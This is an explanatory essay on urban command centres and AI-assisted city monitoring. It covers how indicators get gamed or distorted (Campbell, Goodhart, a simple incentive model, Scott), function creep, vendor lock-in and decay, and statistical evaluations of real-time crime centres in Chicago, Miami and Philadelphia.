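# What urban command centres reveal about AI-enabled state monitoring and its failure modes

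## What an urban command centre is and how it can fail

An urban command centre is a room or platform where a city combines live feeds and records from several agencies to watch events and direct a response. The feeds come from sources such as traffic cameras, rain gauges and emergency calls, and the records come from departments such as water, health and property tax. Cities in Brazil, India, China and the United States run such centres, and American police and city managers have worked with early versions since the 1990s. The centres therefore provide a long record of what happens when a government can suddenly observe more about its residents, its firms and its own officials. Artificial intelligence (AI) now extends what they can observe, and in some cities software already analyses camera images and dispatches officers.

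### One flooded road, six steps

A command centre works as a chain. Staff and software collect data, combine it, score it, display it and dispatch somebody to deal with the problem, such as a road underpass that floods in a storm. Managers then judge the staff by the result.

When an underpass floods, data collection starts before any official has noticed. A sensor measures the water's depth, a traffic camera films the queue, and a few stuck drivers complain on their phones. Rio de Janeiro, whose operations centre is probably the most famous, had more than 800 cameras and 130 rain gauges online in 2014. The Durham University researchers Luque-Ayala and Marvin report in *The maintenance of urban circulation* that users of the navigation app Waze also sent the city over 750,000 alerts a day.

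Those readings usually belong to different departments, which keep them in different formats. Combining them means converting them to a common format and placing them on one map. In July 2020 the Xin'anjiang Reservoir in eastern China opened its floodgates for the first time in nine years. Officials in nearby Jiande then combined water levels, weather, road conditions and disaster reports from several bureaus on one platform, according to the Hangzhou government's *City brain helps prevent floods in Jiande* (2020).

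Scoring turns the collected data into a number, a colour or a rank. Rio's staff used the density of Waze alerts around a spot to tell whether an incident was real and how bad it was. India's Ministry of Housing and Urban Affairs, in its *ICCC Maturity Assessment Framework (IMAF) 2.0* (2023), describes a more ambitious system for a flood-prone city, with maps that continuously show which areas the water may reach in the next 24 to 72 hours. Any such score is an indicator, which stands for something harder to measure. Water depth closely tracks the danger to a car, while recorded crimes track safety much less closely.

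The underpass then turns red on a wall of screens. A dashboard is a screen that shows selected indicators about a city, often live. The selection matters because an operator cannot react to information that nobody chose to display.

The next step is dispatch. In the ministry's flood scenario, the city's prewritten rules trigger much of it, including traffic diversions, the deployment of municipal crews and volunteers, loudspeaker warnings, and a message to the dam authorities about when to release water.

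Some weeks later a manager looks at how long the underpass stayed shut and how many complaints the drainage department closed on time. People tend to leave this step out when they draw the system. The ministry's own software blueprint has only four layers, which acquire data, analyse it, apply rules and communicate. But the same document includes a marking scheme for the centres, which gives full marks for complaint resolution to a centre that resolves over 90% of complaints within the deadline and none to one that resolves under 60%.

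Kitchin, Lauriault and McArdle, in *Knowing and governing cities through urban indicators, city benchmarking and real-time dashboards*, distinguish cities that use indicators to set targets and discipline underperformers from those that treat them as background information. Baltimore is an example of the first kind. City managers there met every week in a special room to review the figures and set new targets. Cities in Flanders, Belgium, share a monitor of nearly 200 indicators that informs policy but is not used to punish anyone. Staff in the second kind of city have less reason to distort the figures, since no one will hold the results against them.

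### Five types of centre

Rio's command centre is a city operations room. About 30 municipal and state bodies work with it, and its 400 staff deal mostly with traffic, weather and emergencies such as power cuts, according to AS/COA's *Melding Technology and Urban Management*, an account of a visit. Serious policing happens elsewhere, and for the 2014 World Cup the state and federal governments set up a separate control room for the police forces and the army. The two rooms exchange information.

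A real-time crime centre, such as New York's, is a police command centre that combines cameras, licence-plate readers, gunshot sensors and databases to support officers and investigators. The steps are the same as for the flooded road, but the map now often shows a person or a car, and a mistake at the scoring step can lead officers to stop the wrong driver.

In India, the centres that cities built under the national Smart Cities Mission are called integrated command and control centres (ICCCs). The ministry's list of services that an ICCC can support includes streetlights, rubbish trucks, property-tax collection and camera surveillance "for law & order". What China calls a city brain is a municipal platform that pools departmental data and analyses it with algorithms. It supports a similar range of services, but the software matters more than the control room.

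Unlike the other types, a public dashboard only displays data to residents, and nobody sends a crew in response. London's, from 2012, showed weather, air quality and train status on a web page. Dublin's followed in 2014, and Kitchin and colleagues helped build it.

These types of centre can overlap. Rio's traffic room has police on its team, and an Indian ICCC can serve as both an operations room and something close to a crime centre on the same day.

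### How the centres spread

Chile tried an early version of the command centre in the 1970s, a hexagonal room with screens for steering the national economy. The modern version began with the New York police in 1994, when the commissioner, William Bratton, turned the paper crime maps of a former officer, Jack Maple, into a system called CompStat. Under CompStat, commanders answer for their precinct's crime figures at regular meetings. Bratton hoped that timely figures and constant follow-up would bring crime down. *Mission Control*, a history of the urban dashboard in Places Journal, describes how Baltimore's mayor applied the idea to city government in 1999 as CitiStat. The mayor faced high crime and high taxes, and wanted departments to account for themselves. Dozens of American cities copied CitiStat.

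Rio built its command centre after floods and landslides in April 2010 killed more than 200 people in the state and left 15,000 homeless (15,000 families, by Luque-Ayala and Marvin's account). The mayor admitted that the city's preparedness had been "less than zero", according to The Next Web's *How Data is Making Rio de Janeiro a Smarter City* (2011). He brought in IBM, and the $14 million centre opened on 31 December, in time for the next rainy season. Officials wanted early warning of storms, and from the centre they could set off sirens in the hillside settlements most at risk. They also had to prepare for the World Cup and the Olympics.

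Hangzhou's city administration asked for help with traffic in April 2016, and the technology company Alibaba launched City Brain there that October, according to *Platform urbanism and the Chinese smart city* (Caprotti and Liu, 2020). Within weeks of a pilot in one district, Alibaba was reporting that traffic moved 11% faster, as the South China Morning Post noted in *Alibaba Cloud to use artificial intelligence to smooth Hangzhou traffic flow*. The company later gave a figure of 15.3%. Caprotti and Liu are rightly wary of these figures, which come from the supplier, cover short periods and measure only speed. City Brain's founder, writing for UN-Habitat (2026), describes a broader aim, presenting the project as a non-profit initiative and an answer to the wasteful use of resources in fast-growing cities.

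About half of India's planned ICCCs were running in January 2021, and by October 2023 all 100 cities in the programme had a working one. The ministry wanted faster responses to incidents, better communication between departments, and what it calls "real-time urban planning". It also wanted the centres to keep running after the programme that paid for them ended, so it now marks cities on whether they have a business plan.

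### Four ways to fail

Indicator distortion is a change in an indicator that does not reflect a change in what it stands for. It can come from deliberate gaming or from the act of measuring. If a drainage department must close 90% of flood complaints on time, staff can meet the target quickly by marking complaints as resolved while the underpass is still wet. The Indian ministry seems to have expected this, because it cuts a centre's marks in proportion to the complaints that residents reopen. A centre that earned 10 marks but had a fifth of its cases reopened keeps 8. The correction works only if residents bother to complain twice. Indicators can also be distorted without cheating. If the city launches an app for reporting flooded streets, reports can rise even in a year when the streets are drier. The pressure to game comes from managers' judgements at the last step, but it distorts what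 staff record at the first. According to an EBSCO reference entry, former New York officers have alleged that pressure for lower crime figures under CompStat led colleagues to manipulate the records.

Function creep is the use of a system or its data for a purpose other than the one for which it was approved. For example, a city might put a camera above an underpass to look for water, and the police might later use it to list the cars on their way to a protest. Function creep becomes possible at the combining step, when one department's data becomes available to all the others, and it causes harm at dispatch. Rio's centre began with floods and soon watched traffic jams and even street brawls. It is a milder example, if it is one at all, since its planners designed it for everyday operations as well as emergencies. In India, the ministry lists flood management, Covid-19 management and predictive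 policing as services for the same platform, and it rewards cities for adding more. A centre with over 40 uses in operation earns 75 marks on that item, against 10 for a centre with ten or fewer. Each use may have proper approval, and the ministry does ask for access controls and privacy guidelines, but the scoring still gives cities a continuing reason to find new uses for their data.

Vendor lock-in occurs when a city keeps depending on a supplier because leaving would cost more than staying. For example, the supplier's software might store flood sensor readings in a format that only its own programs can open. If the supplier doubles the price at renewal, the city pays, because the alternative is to replace the sensors and lose the past readings. Lock-in arises at the combining and scoring steps, where a private company's code sits between the city and its own data. For this reason, the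 ministry tells cities to follow open standards and avoid proprietary algorithms, though this advice mostly helps cities that have not yet signed a contract.

People who worry about surveillance usually have those three failures in mind. The fourth is non-use and decay, where equipment stops working or nobody acts on what the screen shows. For example, an underpass sensor might die in March and leave the map green through the monsoon, or the sensor might work and turn the map red when the drainage crew has no pump. Decay happens at the collection stage, and non-use happens between display and dispatch. The ministry takes this failure seriously enough to give a fifth of its infrastructure marks for the share of installed devices that still work, and another fifth for the share of purchased devices that the city has installed. Public dashboards can fail this way too, and Places Journal notes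 that some early ones were already abandoned by the mid-2010s. Decay also makes the other failures harder to judge. A centre that hardly functions cannot do much harm, so we can learn little from its clean record about a centre that works.

### What software does and what people still do

Much of the early part of the chain now runs without people. Hangzhou's warning systems monitor tunnels and underpasses for floodwater in real time, according to the Hangzhou government's *The Art of Governance* (2026), so the underpass example above is realistic. By 2020 City Brain could recognise 12 kinds of traffic incident in camera images, and it reported more than 2,500 incidents a day. This is automated flagging, in which software selects people, vehicles or firms for official attention. Alibaba put the accuracy at 95%. If that means 95 in every 100 flags were right, the system still produced about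 125 false alerts a day, which are flags on people or things that do not match what the system is meant to detect.

Scoring has advanced the most. In January the Shanghai government reported in *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026) that its traffic model, which had learned from frontline officers and signal engineers, raises congestion alerts within 5 to 10 seconds and with 96.7% accuracy. At one junction the model traced the jams to a full hospital car park. The city changed the lanes, and average speed rose from 17.5 to 26.4 km/h. This result covers only one junction and was reported by the city itself, and the accuracy figure for alerts doesn't show how many jams the model missed. Language models are now in use too. Hangzhou relaunched its platform as City Brain 3.0 on 31 March 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and a virtual police officer that guides residents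 through paperwork, according to China Services Info's *Hangzhou launches City Brain 3.0, advancing smart governance* (2025). The city had already announced a version 3.0 in June 2020.

Cities differ in how much they automate dispatch. As early as 2018, City Brain sent traffic officers to incidents through phone alerts, without a human dispatcher. Cities have been slower to automate these decisions where a mistake could drown people. In Ningbo, south of Hangzhou Bay, a digital twin (a live computer model of the real system) shows which of 16 large reservoirs are close to full, but human dispatchers adjust the releases (China Daily, 2026). In Rio, officials argued for hours during a storm in April 2014 before deciding against an evacuation. People also still do the physical work and most of the judging. Software prepares the figures for the weekly meeting, but a mayor or police chief decides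 how they affect someone's career.

### The kinds of evidence

Each source of evidence on the four failures has a blind spot. Economists and criminologists can compare crime in places with and without a centre, but they mostly rely on police figures, which the centre may itself distort, and robbery has no independent instrument of the kind that measures air pollution. Surveys and inspections can reveal what officers leave out of the records, if people tell the truth. Researchers who sit in the control room learn how staff really use the screens, but they see only one or two rooms, usually by invitation. The Inter-American Development Bank's *International Case Studies of Smart Cities* (2016) shows the risk of depending on the city for access and information. It judged Rio's centre a success on the basis of site visits, publications and interviews with the city's own representatives. Auditors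 find dead cameras and one-sided contracts but rarely ask whether the city became safer. Court files and leaked documents can prove that function creep happened somewhere, but not how common it is, because they miss the cases nobody exposed. Trials of automated flagging measure error rates under trial conditions, which may be easier than a wet street at night. A finding deserves more trust when two of these methods support it independently. When they disagree, the reason is often that one of them measured the centre's own output.

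## The theory of why indicators stop measuring what they should

Drainage crews who close a complaint while the road is still wet are distorting an indicator in a way that social scientists described in the 1970s. Two short statements from that decade, Campbell's law and Goodhart's law, still frame most of the discussion. Later writers worked out parts of the mechanism, and their arguments show fairly precisely when a city should distrust its own figures.

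### Campbell and Goodhart

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, the American psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) examined how to tell whether a government programme has achieved something. He proposed what he called "pessimistic laws": the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure people will feel to corrupt it, and the more apt the number will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Damage to the process is more serious than damage to the number, since a police force can keep poor records and still do decent work.

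Campbell's police example shows both. Some American forces judged themselves by the clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint, or by recording it only after solving the case, and this was hard to detect because no independent record of complaints existed. Campbell also cited Jerome Skolnick, who found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. False confessions raised the clearance rate, and the police stopped looking for whoever had committed the other break-ins.

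Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. His most interesting case compares voting and the census in Chicago. Voting had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right to, because votes decided who got jobs and money, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. The comparison covers only one city and rests on reputations for honesty, but it suggests that how a figure is used can matter more than the precautions around it.

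Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, came to a similar view from monetary policy. Britain adopted a new approach to managing money in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper from a 1975 Sydney conference, called the experience troublesome. Statistical relationships that central banks relied on were breaking down. The oil shock and inflation explained some of this, but as he recalled in *Goodhart's Law* (2018), the breakdowns seemed worst for the quantities the banks had chosen as targets. His law, which he meant as a throwaway joke, is that a reliable statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes".

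An indicator can stop measuring what it should even if nobody lies. Rio's operators, for example, treat a cluster of Waze alerts as a sign of a serious incident, which works because drivers send alerts for their own reasons. If the city began repairing whichever streets produced the most alerts, residents of a neglected street would learn to send more of them. Even if every alert were true, operators could no longer judge how serious an incident was from the density of alerts.

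### One official, two kinds of improvement

A small model makes Campbell's argument more exact. Suppose that a city rewards an official with b for each unit of improvement in the figures. The reward could be money, promotion or an easier time at the weekly meeting. The official can produce real improvement, r, and false improvement, m, and the manager sees only the total. Real improvement costs the official r²/2 in effort, so each unit is harder than the last. False improvement costs m²/(2g), which covers the trouble of altering records and the fear of discovery. Here g is the ease of falsifying: when g is high, cheating is cheap. The official chooses r and m to make this as large as possible:

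b(r + m) − r²/2 − m²/(2g)

The official keeps adding each kind of improvement until one more unit costs as much as it earns, which is b. One more unit of real improvement costs r (the derivative of r²/2), so r = b. One more unit of false improvement costs m/g, so m = gb.

| Reward b | Ease of falsifying g | Real gain r | False gain m | Reported gain | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 20% |
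| 20 | 0.25 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 20% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |

With b = 10 and g = 0.25, the official reports a gain of 12.5, of which 10 is real. Doubling the reward doubles both the real gain and the false one, so the false share stays the same. That share is gb/(b + gb), which simplifies to g/(1 + g).

The model is useful for thinking about CompStat, whose defenders point to real falls in crime and whose critics point to altered reports. In the model, real gains and cheating occur together, so evidence of one doesn't rule out the other.

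If g were 0.25 for every official and the manager knew it, dividing each report by 1.25 would recover the real gain. Cheating does harm when g differs between officials and the manager doesn't know by how much. Suppose two precinct commanders each achieve a real gain of 10, but one has g = 0.25 and the other, whose records are easier to alter, has g = 1. They report gains of 12.5 and 20, and the manager promotes the second.

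The model also implies how strong the reward should be. If each unit of real improvement is worth 10 to the city, and the official's effort and the cost of cheating count as losses, the best reward is 10/(1 + g), which is 8 when g is 0.25 and 5 when g is 1. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) makes the general point in a footnote. If manipulating a measure wastes resources, the employer should weaken the incentive, balancing that waste against the extra genuine work the incentive produces.

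The result about the false share depends on some generous assumptions. It assumes that cheating takes no time away from real work, and that the first small lie has so little downside that everybody tells one, although plenty of real officials would refuse. It also assumes that g does not change when b does. But g should fall if a city hires auditors when it raises the stakes, and it should rise, along with the false share, if higher stakes give everyone in the department a reason to cover for each other.

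### Effort leaves whatever nobody measures

The official in the model has only one duty. Most people who work under a command centre have several, and the screens show some of these duties much better than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom built their theory for this situation. They started from the American argument over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, and critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill whatever the test covered.

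Suppose a worker will willingly put in a certain amount of time for a flat wage and doesn't mind how it is divided between tasks. The employer can then ask for a sensible mixture. If the employer adds a bonus for the one task it can measure, the worker will spend every hour on that task, because both tasks are equally tiring but only one earns the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract of this kind has no bonus. The proof holds even for a worker who is indifferent to financial risk, whereas economists had usually explained weak incentives by workers' dislike of risk.

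In a flood-prone city, a drainage crew might spend five hours a day answering complaints and three clearing drains before anyone complains. The city then starts paying the crew for each complaint it closes. The crew stops its preventive clearing, the next storm produces more complaints, the crew closes those too, and the dashboard shows record productivity. An auditor would find nothing wrong with the records, because every closed complaint is genuine.

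Real tasks are rarely such perfect substitutes. Holmstrom and Milgrom have a more general formula, and when the employer can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, the best reward for the measured task is:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more work on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The ratio in brackets, which comes from the worker's cost function, is how much unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 12 and the worker drops half a unit, the best reward is 4. If the worker drops nine tenths of a unit, the best reward is slightly below zero, so the city would do better to discourage the measured task. The ratio is negative when doing one task makes the other easier. For example, a patrol officer who gets to know a neighbourhood while answering calls may also become better at preventing trouble there.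 The city should then reward the measured task more generously.

Their main practical advice is that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one person, who can work for strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure ones to someone on a flat wage. Their supporting evidence comes from private business. For example, fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while the managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profit. That fits the theory, but franchising has other explanations, and evidence from restaurants may not apply to police precincts.

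### When the figures move and nobody has cheated

Figures can also change because a city starts recording more of what happens. Suppose a district has 1,000 thefts a year and the police record 400 of them. New cameras and a reporting app raise the recorded share from 40% to 55%, while the number of thefts falls to 900. The police now record 495 thefts, 24% more than before, although theft fell by 10%. Campbell also wrote that for many crimes, changes in the rate reflect police activity rather than the number of crimes committed.

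Gaming the figures normally makes an official look better, whereas closer monitoring tends to make a district look worse, so each can mask the other's effect. If a commander in the same district pressured staff to reclassify 95 of those thefts as lost property, the chart would show 400 again. A reader would conclude that nothing had changed, when theft had fallen, detection had improved and staff had falsified records.

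Watching people also changes their behaviour, at least for a while. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance*, used fieldwork in China and two pilot surveillance projects that happened to coincide with national social surveys. They argue that pervasive monitoring makes people comply with everyday rules because they police themselves and watch one another. The effect weakens as people get used to the cameras and revise their sense of the risk. Evaluators who stop after the first year could therefore mistake a temporary gain for a lasting one. The survey answers also call for some caution, since people who feel watched may be careful about what they tell an interviewer.

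Gaming should grow with the stakes, and extra recording with the number of cameras and sensors. In principle, a researcher can therefore separate the two distortions by changing one of these factors while holding the other constant. This is difficult when a city installs new sensors and starts new accountability meetings at the same time.

### Scott on what a state can see

These arguments take the choice of indicator as given. The political scientist James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), asked how states come to count some things and ignore others. His central term is legibility. A society is legible when an official who has never been there can understand it from a register or a map. Scott argues that states have worked for centuries to make societies legible through permanent surnames, standard measures and land surveys. He compares the results to "abridged maps", which show only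 the part of life that interested the official.

In the late eighteenth century, German foresters counted only the timber revenue a forest could yield each year. That left out fodder, fruit, medicinal bark and nearly all wildlife except the large game that aristocrats hunted. The foresters then replanted the land to suit the accounts, with a single species of the same age in straight rows. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), a summary of his own argument, Scott notes that yields were good for nearly a century, then fell steeply once the soil built up by the old forest was exhausted. Nobody needed to falsify the timber count for it to mislead, because the foresters had destroyed things they weren't counting that the timber depended on. Reviewers would have judged the scheme a success after ten or even fifty years.

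People also adapt to what is counted. From the 1790s to 1917, France taxed houses by their doors and windows, on the assumption that bigger houses had more of them. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible. The treasury recovered its money by raising the rate per opening, but Scott says the damage to rural health lasted more than a century. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because the number of openings stopped being a reliable measure of house size once it was taxed.

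Scott doesn't think that states should stop simplifying. Residents of Durham, Connecticut, call one road the Guilford Road, while residents of Guilford call it the Durham Road. Several other nearby towns have their own Durham Road. An injured driver who gives an ambulance dispatcher that name could bleed to death before the ambulance finds the right road, which is why the state calls it Route 77. Command centres do much of their good through this kind of standardisation. In Scott's account, simplification leads to disaster only when combined with an uncritical faith in planning, an authoritarian state willing to force the plan through, and a society too weak to resist. If he is right, the same dashboard should do less damage in a city where residents can object and get an answer.

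### Why bad news doesn't reach the ruler

An outsider who does not understand a place needs a guide, and the guide can mislead him. *Perhaps Sometimes* (2010), the economist Brad DeLong's reply to Scott in Cato Unbound, gives an example from the late Roman empire. The landlord Flavius Apion kept armed men who beat his tenants when they displeased him. The emperor Justinian worried about such private forces, but Apion also headed Justinian's bureaucracy. DeLong argues that being invisible to the state did not make the tenants free, because it left them under the landlord's power.

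This problem is acute for authoritarian governments. They need reliable information about their officials, but those officials have strong reasons to hide bad news and can often recruit the people who are supposed to monitor them. The central government's bans on damaging news make the problem worse, according to a former Yale researcher quoted by Science Norway. Pan and Chen (2018) point out in *Concealing Corruption* that every official in the middle of the hierarchy wants to know what the level below is doing while keeping information from the level above.

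Leaked emails from the propaganda department of one Chinese prefecture let the researchers show this in practice. The emails included 643 monitoring reports, covering 3,423 online complaints from 2012 to 2014, and showed which reports went to the province and which stayed within the prefecture. Complaints about schools or pollution were more likely to be passed on than complaints that accused the prefecture's own government of graft or violence. The department also shielded counties whose leaders had personal ties to the prefecture's leaders, and was more willing to report other counties. It rarely invented anything and mostly left things out. Omission is hard to punish, which in the model means a high g. Most of the complaints stayed public on websites that the prefecture did not control, so more data alone did not solve the problem. This evidence comes from only one prefecture, and nobody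 can say how typical it is.

Chinese economic figures offer a rough test of whether higher stakes lead to more false gains. In *Juking the Stats*, Wallace (2014) argues that officials are more likely to manipulate politically sensitive data at politically sensitive times. In *Cheat and Get Promoted*, Shen (2024) compared official growth with growth in satellite measurements of night-time light for 330 cities from 1998 to 2020. The gap widened significantly in the years of the national Party Congress, as the model predicts if those years matter more for promotion. Night-time light is a crude measure of an economy, but there is no obvious reason for its errors to follow the political calendar.

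One answer is to bypass the officials. Gao (2016), in *Bypass the Lying Mouths*, describes how Chinese authorities collect raw data directly instead of letting each level report to the next. Gao thinks this strengthens the state's knowledge of its localities, though it works less well for some kinds of data. Central sensors, such as automatic pollution monitors, take the idea further. A sensor that local officials cannot tamper with lowers g for whatever it measures. The multitask argument still applies, however, because officials can shift their effort toward what the sensor measures and away from everything else.

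A sensor can also mislead the person who trusts it. Junkai Chen (2025), in *Digital Centralization and Autocracy*, ran an experiment with over 2,000 Chinese officials, based on the rule that each area must keep a minimum amount of farmland. When plots become unfit for crops, local officials quietly substitute others, but a satellite image shows only that the first plot is bare. Participants who played superiors gave stricter orders when they had satellite data. Participants who played subordinates and knew about the satellite at first reported the real situation more diligently, but turned increasingly to deception after the experimenters simulated refusals of their appeals. The choices were hypothetical and nobody's career depended on them. Chen also registered the study after it had finished, so the registration can't show which results were predicted in advance. Farrell, Newman and Wallace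 (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that where people cannot protest openly, leaders may never find out that their AI software is biased.

### The size of g

If these arguments are right, a city's reports would diverge from independent measures as the stakes rise. The gap would be widest for events that leave no trace outside the department. A theft can go uncounted if the desk officer doesn't record it, but a murder is harder to hide because there is a body. Staff would also neglect duties that no screen shows, and figures would jump when new sensors were installed, even if nothing else had changed.

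The theory does not give g a value, and g cannot be estimated from the city's own reports. Suppose that a real improvement of r costs r²/(2k), where k is how easy it is to make things better. The official then delivers kb of real improvement and reports b(k + g). With b = 10, a reported gain of 12.5 could mean that k = 1 and g = 0.25, in which case 10 of it is real, or that k = 0.25 and g = 1, in which case only 2.5 is real. Changing the reward would not distinguish the two cases, because the reported gain would still be the same in both. The theory also does not predict whether AI will raise or lower g, since software can check records and can also fabricate plausible ones. To estimate g, a researcher needs a measure of real improvement that the official did not influence, such as a satellite reading or a survey of victims.

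## Statistical evaluations of real-time crime centres

Most evaluations of real-time crime centres count crimes and solved cases from police records, figures that a centre and its commanders can influence. The statistical methods deal with a different problem, that crime might have fallen without a centre.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Chicago opened its first centres in early 2017, after murders in the city rose about 60% in a year. Each centre is a room in one police district where two officers, a supervisor and a civilian analyst work with camera feeds, gunshot sensors and police databases. In the first year, shootings fell 33% in the districts with centres and 14% across the city, according to The Trace's *Baltimore Hits Pause on Gun Violence Command Centers* (2020).

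Difference-in-differences subtracts one group's change from the other's, which here gives a gap of 19 percentage points. The method assumes that both groups would have changed at the same rate without the centres. That is hard to believe in Chicago, because the city put its first centres in the districts with the most gun violence and the largest recent increases. A more ordinary year usually follows an exceptionally bad one, so shootings in those districts would probably have fallen furthest even without the centres.

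A synthetic control compares a district with a weighted average of other places instead of the citywide figure. Suppose District 7, which got the first centre, had 40 shootings in one month and 30 in the next before it opened. District A had 50 and 30, and District B had 30 and 30. The average of A and B is 40 and 30, the same as District 7. After the centre opens, A has 40 shootings and B has 20, so the predicted number for District 7 is 30. If District 7 has 24, the estimate is that the centre cut shootings by 20%.

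The real calculation uses many months and chooses the weights that bring the blend's past as close as possible to the district's own. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, so no blend can have more shootings than the worst district in it. This makes a close match difficult when the centre is in one of the most violent districts in the city. Slides on the website of NISS (2019), an American statistics institute, show that for District 7 the researchers could instead blend police beats from the 16 districts without centres. Some of those beats resemble District 7, even though the districts as a whole may look very different from it.

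### Shootings in Chicago

In *Real-Time Crime Centers in Chicago*, a RAND evaluation, Hollywood, McKay and colleagues (2019) used difference-in-differences to model ten types of major crime and estimated reductions of between 3% and 17%. They concluded that a district that adds a centre can expect a fall in at least some of the ten, including shootings, robbery and burglary.

Chicago's districts opened their centres at different times between January 2017 and February 2019, which creates a subtler problem. When a late district opens its centre, the method partly compares it with districts that already have one. Suppose the first centre cuts monthly shootings from 100 to 70, but they climb back to 90 as enthusiasm wears off. During that rise, a second district opens a centre that cuts its shootings from 100 to 70. The true effect is a fall of 30, but because shootings in the first district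 rose by 20, the estimated effect is a fall of 50.

Kapustin, Neumann and Ludwig (2022) make this objection to the RAND study in *Policing and Management*. Using several methods, including synthetic controls, they estimated that shootings fell by 32% in the first month and 21% over the first three months, with no detectable change in arrests, stops or uses of force. The reductions shrank after three months, which suggests that the objection matters. If their estimates are right, much of the 19-point gap over the first year probably came from the surge dying down.

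The researchers disclose a conflict of interest, since their centre, the University of Chicago Crime Lab, supplied the first analysts for the police. The Crime Lab's web summary, *Strategic Decision Support Centers*, reports the 21% fall in shootings but not that the effect faded. It also puts the three-month fall in violent felonies at 8%, whereas the paper's introduction seems to give 21% for both shootings and violent felonies.

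The paper also contains something close to a randomised experiment. The centres used a program called HunchLab, which marked small high-crime areas for extra patrols and partly randomised which ones officers saw. This let the researchers check whether officers spent more time in an area because it had appeared on the screen. In some districts they did, and in others they largely ignored the program. Commanders might have had good local reasons to ignore it, but the researchers found no sign that extra patrols were less useful in those districts. These estimates are noisy.

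In February 2021, Philadelphia police began giving 435 smartphones to officers in three districts and set up crime information centres at the same time. In *Crime Prevention Through Intelligence and Information Sharing*, Chalfin, Ridgeway and colleagues (2022) compared those districts with six others that had similar levels of serious crime but no phones, and called the evidence on the phones mixed. A year later, relatively few officers used the phones regularly, and a handful of enthusiasts did most of the reporting to the centres' analysts. When few people use a tool, an evaluation will find little effect even if the tool is good.

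### Solving more cases

Helping detectives solve crimes is a more modest aim for real-time crime centres than preventing crime, and the evidence for it is somewhat better.

*Do real-time crime centers improve case clearance?* (Arietti, 2023) compares months with and without a working centre in 23 Chicago districts over the 84 months from 2013 to 2019, controlling for cameras, gunshot sensors, workload, poverty and season. With a centre, clearance rates were higher in relative terms by 5% for violent crime, 12% for property crime and 11% for all crime. The average district cleared 117 of its 295 violent crimes a month, so a 5% increase would be about six more cases. The property crime clearance rate would rise from about 16.5% to 18.5%.

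The figure for all crime is more doubtful than the other two because it includes drug and weapons offences. Police often discover these by catching somebody, so the case is solved as soon as it is recorded. Subtracting violent and property crimes from Arietti's monthly averages leaves about 105 other offences per district, of which police cleared 96. Ten more drug arrests per district each month would therefore raise the overall clearance rate by about 2%, even if police solved no more violent or property crimes. Kapustin and colleagues found that drug and gun charges did become a larger share of arrests after the centres opened. Such arrests are unlikely to explain all of the 11% rise, since that would take about 50 extra arrests per district each month.

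Arietti describes the results as robust, but some of the checks weaken them. American police can clear a case "by exception" when they have enough evidence for an arrest but cannot make one, for example because the suspect has died. Excluding homicide, exceptions made up almost half of cleared violent crimes and about a quarter of cleared property crimes. When Arietti left them out, the effects on violent and property crime were no longer statistically significant. Dropping them leaves fewer cases, which could have made a real effect harder to detect. But exceptions also depend on officers' judgement that they had enough evidence, the kind of discretion that worried Campbell about clearance rates. The violent-crime result also lost significance when Arietti changed how the model accounted for differences between neighbourhoods.

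Miami's centre seems at first to do far better. An evaluation summarised by Arietti compared 648 violent crimes that received the centre's help with a sample of cases that did not. The odds of clearance were 66% higher for the assisted cases. If police cleared 40% of unassisted cases, the Chicago average for violent crime, they would have cleared about 53% of assisted ones. They did not clear the assisted cases any faster, which is a little surprising for a centre promoted for its speed.

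The Miami centre helped with only a small share of violent crimes, and the choice of cases could bias estimates of its effect. Suppose that half of all robberies happen near a camera, and that police solve 50% of those and 30% of the rest. Suppose also that the centre takes only robberies near a camera and contributes nothing to solving them. Its cases would have a 50% clearance rate, compared with about 40% for a random sample of all the others, so their odds of being solved would be 50% higher. The study adjusted for neighbourhood, type of crime and features of the case, which removes some of this bias. It could not adjust for reasons that led officers to call the centre but were never recorded in the case file. Selection could also make the centre look less effective than it is, if officers ask for help mainly when they are stuck.

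Arietti suggests that the Chicago effect is smaller because it averages over every violent crime, including the many that the centre did not work on. That is plausible, but selection in Miami could also explain the difference. The Chicago design is less exposed to selection because analysts cannot improve a district's overall rate by picking easy cases.

If the centres do help, the equipment may not be the reason. Piza, Connealy and colleagues (2025), in *The relative and joint effects of gunshot detection technology and video surveillance*, asked whether sensors and cameras help Chicago police solve shootings. They compared shootings that the technology covered with a group of other shootings, weighted to closely resemble them. They found no effect from sensors, cameras or the two together, for either fatal or nonfatal shootings. Police were more likely to solve nonfatal shootings where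 there was a crime centre. This gives Arietti some support, but the study included the centres only as a control variable and was not designed to test them, and Arietti co-wrote it.

Earlier research on the individual devices is patchy. Arietti's review found that cameras helped police solve modestly more thefts and other property crimes in some studies but not in others. Plate readers have helped with car theft and robbery. Gunshot sensors bring officers to the scene faster and detect gunfire that nobody reported, but studies disagree on whether police then solve more cases. The centres may get better results because they bring people together. Chicago police told the RAND researchers that meetings between centre staff, detectives and prosecutors helped them build evidence for charges.

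### More recorded crime in Baltimore

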